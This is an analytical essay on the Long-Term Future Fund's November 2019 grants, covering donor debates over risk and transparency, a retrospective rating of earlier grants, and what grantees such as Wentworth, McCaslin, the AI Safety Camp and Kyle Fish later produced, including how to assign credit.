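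Larks's argument is harder to apply to MIRI. Donors had long known about MIRI and could give to it directly. But Helen Toner, who wrote up the grant, called it challenging to evaluate because it kept much of its research private and much of the rest did not fit into an established discipline. Many donors might therefore have wanted help evaluating it. Toner cited the team's record, some recent hires and promising signs from outside reviewers, most notably *The Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of one of MIRI's papers on decision theory.

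EA Funds published the report on its own site in April, but the Long-Term Future Fund did not post it to the forum until September. Most of the seven comments there were about the philosophy paper. One reader argued that one accepted paper in a couple of years was a very low bar for an organisation, since many doctoral students do better alone. Another replied that the journal ranked fourth in a poll of general philosophy journals and accepted about 5% of submissions. The first reader compared this with about 25% at top computer science conferences and was somewhat impressed, but still thought one paper should not count for much given MIRI's size.

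In its September 2020 report, the Long-Term Future Fund adopted much of Habryka's and Larks's reasoning. It planned to keep focusing on individuals and small projects, because individual donors could not easily fund them and large grantmakers were less active in that area. Five of the eight regular grants in the report went to individuals, but two AI research groups and a group promoting better voting methods received $200,000 of the $327,900.

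For one of them, AI Impacts, Gleave explained that the fund often tried to pay a "fair share" of an established organisation's budget, based on the fund's share of all the money available in the field. It paid about a fifth of AI Impacts' budget. Paying only a share encourages organisations to find several funders, so that losing one is less dangerous. Gooen had wanted the LTFF to play a similar role.

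### Risk and legibility

Donors' complaints about risk mostly concern the fund as a whole. The main discussion took place under Deere's December 2019 update, which he posted while CEA was still checking the November grants. A commenter asked why EA Funds rated the LTFF "medium-high risk" instead of high, and compared it with a sister fund's grant to Fortify Health. That project had to add nutrients to food and get people to eat it, and there was already strong evidence that fortification works. The LTFF's grants usually depended on a longer chain of events with much less evidence.

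Deere thought a grantee's maturity mattered too. He contrasted MIRI, with its financial controls and published research, with an early-career researcher working alone on speculative mathematics, or someone writing fiction about important problems. The November round included both of these kinds of grantee.

Another commenter pointed out that many risky grants to individuals could be safer, taken together, than a few grants to solid organisations, because the individuals mostly succeed or fail independently. If each of 15 grants has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. However, this calculation holds only if the managers' mistakes are also independent. In November they relied on a small circle of referees, so one misjudgement could have affected several grants.

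A related complaint was that outsiders could not see why the fund chose certain people. In the forum discussion of the August 2019 grants, which includes *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a reader noted that most of the independent AI safety researchers funded in that round and the previous one had little or no online presence. The reader would rather have funded people who posted good ideas in public, and named John Wentworth among others. Habryka replied that he was usually excited when such people applied, but that few did. The fund gave Wentworth a grant in November, partly because of his public posts. Another person the reader had named explained that they lacked references because they knew few people in the research community, which is a disadvantage when applying to a fund that relies so heavily on testimonials.

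EA Funds surveyed donors in 2020, and the Long-Term Future Fund published some results that September. On a scale from 1 to 10, donors rated their likelihood of recommending the fund to a friend or colleague at 6.5 on average, which the managers considered relatively low. Some satisfied donors had given low scores only because their friends did not care about the long-term future. The survey asked about the fund in general, but the November report appeared on the forum in early January 2020, so it may have influenced some answers.

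Some donors were surprised by how many grants concerned AI risk. The managers stood by those grants, but EA Funds stopped suggesting a default split of donations, so that donors had to choose each fund themselves. Others asked about conflicts of interest, and EA Funds began drafting stricter rules on grants to managers' acquaintances. The managers held their public question session on the forum in December 2020, more than a year after the grants.

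Some donors wanted more grants to established, reputable institutions, which they could judge more easily. This was nearly the opposite of what Larks wanted, and one fund could not fully satisfy both. EA Funds said it would consider a separate option for these donors, perhaps a fund that mainly supported organisations Open Philanthropy had already chosen.

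## What did the funded work lead to?

No published evaluation of the November 2019 round has turned up. The closest is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which, despite its title, assesses only the grants from November 2018 and April 2019. Those grantees had had at least two years to produce results.

Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and did not contact most of them. He described the method as getting 80% of the value in 20% of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23 against what he thought one could have expected of them.

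| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, and six did worse. The share that met expectations ranges from 48% if the other six all failed to 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40%, lower than his table implies. He found this intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

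At first he took finding nothing online as a sign that a grant had failed, but when he followed up on some grants, he learned that the work existed and was unpublished or hard to find. He kept his grant-by-grant notes private, apart from two examples, because most grantees had taken reasonable risks and a mistaken public judgment could hurt them. Some of the fund's managers saw the private version and found it at least somewhat useful.

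Sempere had ties to the fund. Ozzie Gooen, who had received money in one of the rounds under review, suggested the project. Sempere also had a $41,337 grant for a year of research, partly with Gooen, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report. These ties are a reason to want a second reviewer, though his ratings were not flattering to the fund.

We can't apply his percentages to the November 2019 grants. The earlier rounds had a different mix of projects, and four of the November grants were renewals, for which the managers already had some record to judge. The pandemic also began within months of payment, and Kovařík's research visits, the Topos summit and the Toronto camp all depended on travel.

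The fund's later decisions are also evidence. In spring 2021 it funded Wentworth, McCaslin and the AI Safety Camp again, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report reviews what each had done. Habryka was the only manager left from 2019, and two temporary managers, Evan Hubinger and Daniel Eth, wrote up the grants to Wentworth and McCaslin, so these were partly fresh judgements. But all three recipients had applied again and succeeded, which makes them a favourable sample. Together with Fish, whose later career is easy to follow, they had received $129,000 in November 2019, or 28% of the round. We can infer little about the other eleven grants from their results.

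### Wentworth's theory of abstraction

Wentworth has produced the clearest result. By 2021 he had published many articles on the AI Alignment Forum, and the fund gave him $35,000 to test what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that some ways of summarising the world are so natural that very different minds will arrive at them. If it holds, a trained AI system may develop something close to the human concept of a tree, or perhaps of human values, without anyone designing it to.

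Four of the six managers gave this application the highest possible score. Hubinger called the work very exciting, although he did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much about whether alignment might come about this way. He would have supported the grant even if the project had excited him less, because he thought researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure". He also cited two MIRI researchers who were very positive. Their opinion carries weight on this subject, but they belong to the same circle that had vouched for Wentworth in 2019.

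Six years after the first grant, Wentworth and David Lorell set out a more exact theory in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent variable is something that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent variable *L* is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** once we know *L*, learning *X*₁ does not help us predict *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *L*) *P*(*X*₂ | *L*).
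- **Redundancy:** we can work out *L* from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. The coin's bias is very nearly a natural latent, because either batch of flips is usually enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points, and once we know it, the morning's flips don't help us predict the afternoon's. The exact sequence of morning flips is not a natural latent, because nobody could recover it from the afternoon's flips.

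These conditions matter when two agents make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. If the first agent uses a natural latent *L* and the second uses another variable *M* that also satisfies mediation, then *M* contains enough information to work out *L*. When the conditions hold exactly, this follows because the two observations are independent given *M*, and *L* can be worked out from either one. So *L* must be independent of itself given *M*, which is possible only if *M* fixes the value of *L*.

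So if both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's variable into its own. *Natural Latents* applies this to language and science. Words could refer to natural latents, although speakers would still have to find out which word goes with which part of the world. In science, a new theory that explains the same observations as an old one will contain the old theory's natural latents in some form.

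This answers the part of Wentworth's 2019 question about which summaries work and why. It does not settle whether AI systems will have the summaries we care about. Wentworth and Lorell argue that systems with limited bandwidth should tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest mediating variable. They present this as an intuitive expectation and call their conditions a first step. A human value such as "health" may also fail to meet the conditions, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

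Wentworth produced the work and stayed in the field, but the fund's part in this is less certain. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he recalled that he quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before settling on this research. He was already writing on LessWrong and working on problems about agency before he quit, and his first grant came about a year after he left, so the grant clearly did not start the research. It may well have kept the research going, since he considered the LTFF the best funder for work like his.

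### McCaslin's comparison of evolution and deep learning

In November 2019, Habryka wrote that McCaslin planned to publish her comparison of evolution and deep learning soon, but it was still a draft when Eth reviewed her work in 2021. The draft compared how efficiently the two processes improve cognitive abilities and examined whether the same tasks are hard for both. She had also finished a report on how the brains of birds and primates differ in structure and what this means for cognition. The fund had paid for both projects with its first two grants to her, which Eth reviewed together.

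Eth thought the questions were ambitious, important and too speculative for most academics. He judged that McCaslin's evidence largely supported her conclusions. The main weakness was that both projects had too few data points to support strong conclusions, and he suspected more data could be found. He also believed her work deserved more attention and suggested she post unfinished work on the EA Forum, where more people would see it and could respond. He had some doubts about whether working alone suited her best, but he backed a third grant, of $80,401.

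No public version of the comparison with deep learning has turned up. However, McCaslin returned to the subject in 2023 as the mentor of a two-month project by Janvi Ahuja and Schmidt. The project, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, examined a well-known forecast of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. One of the forecast's estimates assumes that training might need as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations.

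Ahuja and Schmidt estimated an upper limit in a different way. They took all the energy that the Earth has received from the sun and converted it into computation, first at the efficiency of the human brain and then at that of the whole human body. This gave about 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, both somewhat below the original estimate. They considered even these figures generous, because most things that absorb sunlight process information far less efficiently than a person does.

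McCaslin was still working in the field in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how AI developers should report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. She was listed as independent, and her co-authors came from research groups and a university.

The $40,000 from November 2019 can be linked most firmly to her third grant, which Eth supported primarily because of what she had produced with the first two. It probably also helped her stay an independent researcher into 2021, whatever she might have done without it. Crediting it with a reporting standard on another subject six years later would be a stretch.

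### The camp and its former participants

Habryka later did the kind of investigation of the AI Safety Camp that he had called for in 2019. He sent a survey to some past participants and talked to others who had gone on to do promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed serious harm. At worst, people thought the camp had been a slightly less valuable use of their time than what they would have done otherwise. He recommended $85,000 for the next edition, which was to have a virtual and an in-person part.

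He still worried about mentoring, which as far as he could tell had not improved much. But he had become more convinced that newcomers needed events like this, and he saw few other events of this kind. He did not report separate results for Toronto, so his survey is better evidence for the programme as a whole than for the $29,000 grant.

Asking people what they would have done otherwise is a good way to tell whether a camp made a difference, though people don't always guess well. The conversations with successful alumni are weaker evidence, because Habryka picked them for their success, and a camp that made no difference would have some successful alumni too. The fund has a better claim to credit here than with most individuals, because Habryka described it as the camp's most central and reliable funder, which suggests the camp would have struggled without the fund's money.

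By 2021 David Krueger, who had agreed to advise Collman's project on debate, had a faculty position at Cambridge, and the fund committed up to $200,000 to his new research group. This supports Habryka's decision to trust Krueger as an adviser, but it is not evidence about Collman's own work.

### Fish, and the problem of credit

Fish had promised a report on technical gaps in biosecurity. He posted a framework for technical progress on biosecurity on 3 November 2021, almost two years after the grant, according to the forum's list of posts by kyle_fish. The post ends with a note that the fund had supported the project.

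The framework covers six kinds of technology: monitoring, forensics, barriers such as masks, diagnostics, preventive measures such as vaccines, and treatments. It sets five goals for each, which are to make it faster, cheaper, more general, more robust and easier to scale up. That gives thirty objectives, such as making vaccines cheaper or making diagnostic tests work on unknown pathogens. Fish illustrated the five goals with genome sequencing, where the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen from about $450 million to about $1,000.

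This is a useful map, but it covers much less than the application described. It does not survey the organisations in the field or identify which of the thirty objectives others are neglecting. Fish may have shared a fuller version privately, since he had left open how he would distribute the report.

His career changed more than his report suggests. He had also wanted the grant to help him decide whether to move into biosecurity, and within months he had made the move. He co-founded Telis Bioscience, a company that used machine learning to design antibodies against new pathogens, and in February 2022 he announced Alvea, a COVID vaccine project.

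Fish later moved again, to Anthropic, which hired him in September 2024 as its first full-time employee working on the welfare of AI systems, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. Two profiles show that he is the same person as the grantee. MATS's *Kyle Fish* names Anthropic's Fish as a co-founder of Telis and Alvea. The forum profile of kyle_fish lists both companies after earlier work on cultivated meat at Tufts University and Mission Barns, which matches Habryka's description of the grantee as a researcher in cultivated meat. Whether Fish "stayed in the field" therefore depends on which field is meant, since he spent some years in biosecurity and then left it for AI welfare, which his application had not mentioned.

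Fish's account of his move into biosecurity bears on how much credit the fund should take for this. In *Writing About My Job*, posted the day before the framework, he wrote that he had grown worried about pandemics while working on cultivated meat. Unsure whether he was ready to change careers, he began a doctorate and took on a few side projects in pandemic preparedness. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours had introduced him to Grigory Khimulya in 2018. About a year later, Khimulya needed somewhere to live in Boston and moved in with Fish and his roommates. They talked about Khimulya's research, and after some months of informal advice Fish left his doctorate to join the company.

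Fish does not mention the grant. It may have paid for one of the side projects, and the time he spent learning about biosecurity may have given him the confidence to leave his doctorate. But he might have joined Khimulya without it. The introduction, the spare room and Khimulya's own earlier grant all contributed, and Fish may not know which of them he needed.

Credit is still hard to assign even if we know exactly how the causes worked. If the career change needed both the grant and the housemate, removing either one would have prevented it, so each gets full credit and the total is 200%. If either would have been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing, so by the same test neither gets any credit.

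Economists sometimes avoid such totals by using the Shapley value, which gives each contributor the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Sempere had this in mind when he assessed Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000 since his grant. But he also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund could claim only part of the credit.

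For Fish, the Shapley value would give the grant half the credit in both of the cases above. That is a fair way to share praise, but a donor wants to know whether the money changed anything, and it did so only in the first case.

The fund's way of choosing people makes it harder to tell what its grants caused. Sempere noticed that grantees did much better if they had already done the kind of work they applied to do. They had often started unpaid and shown that they could do the work before they received money. A manager who picks such people will back many successes, but many of those people would have found a way to continue without the grant. Tracking applicants whom the fund narrowly turned down could show more, but they have even more reason than the grantees to want privacy.
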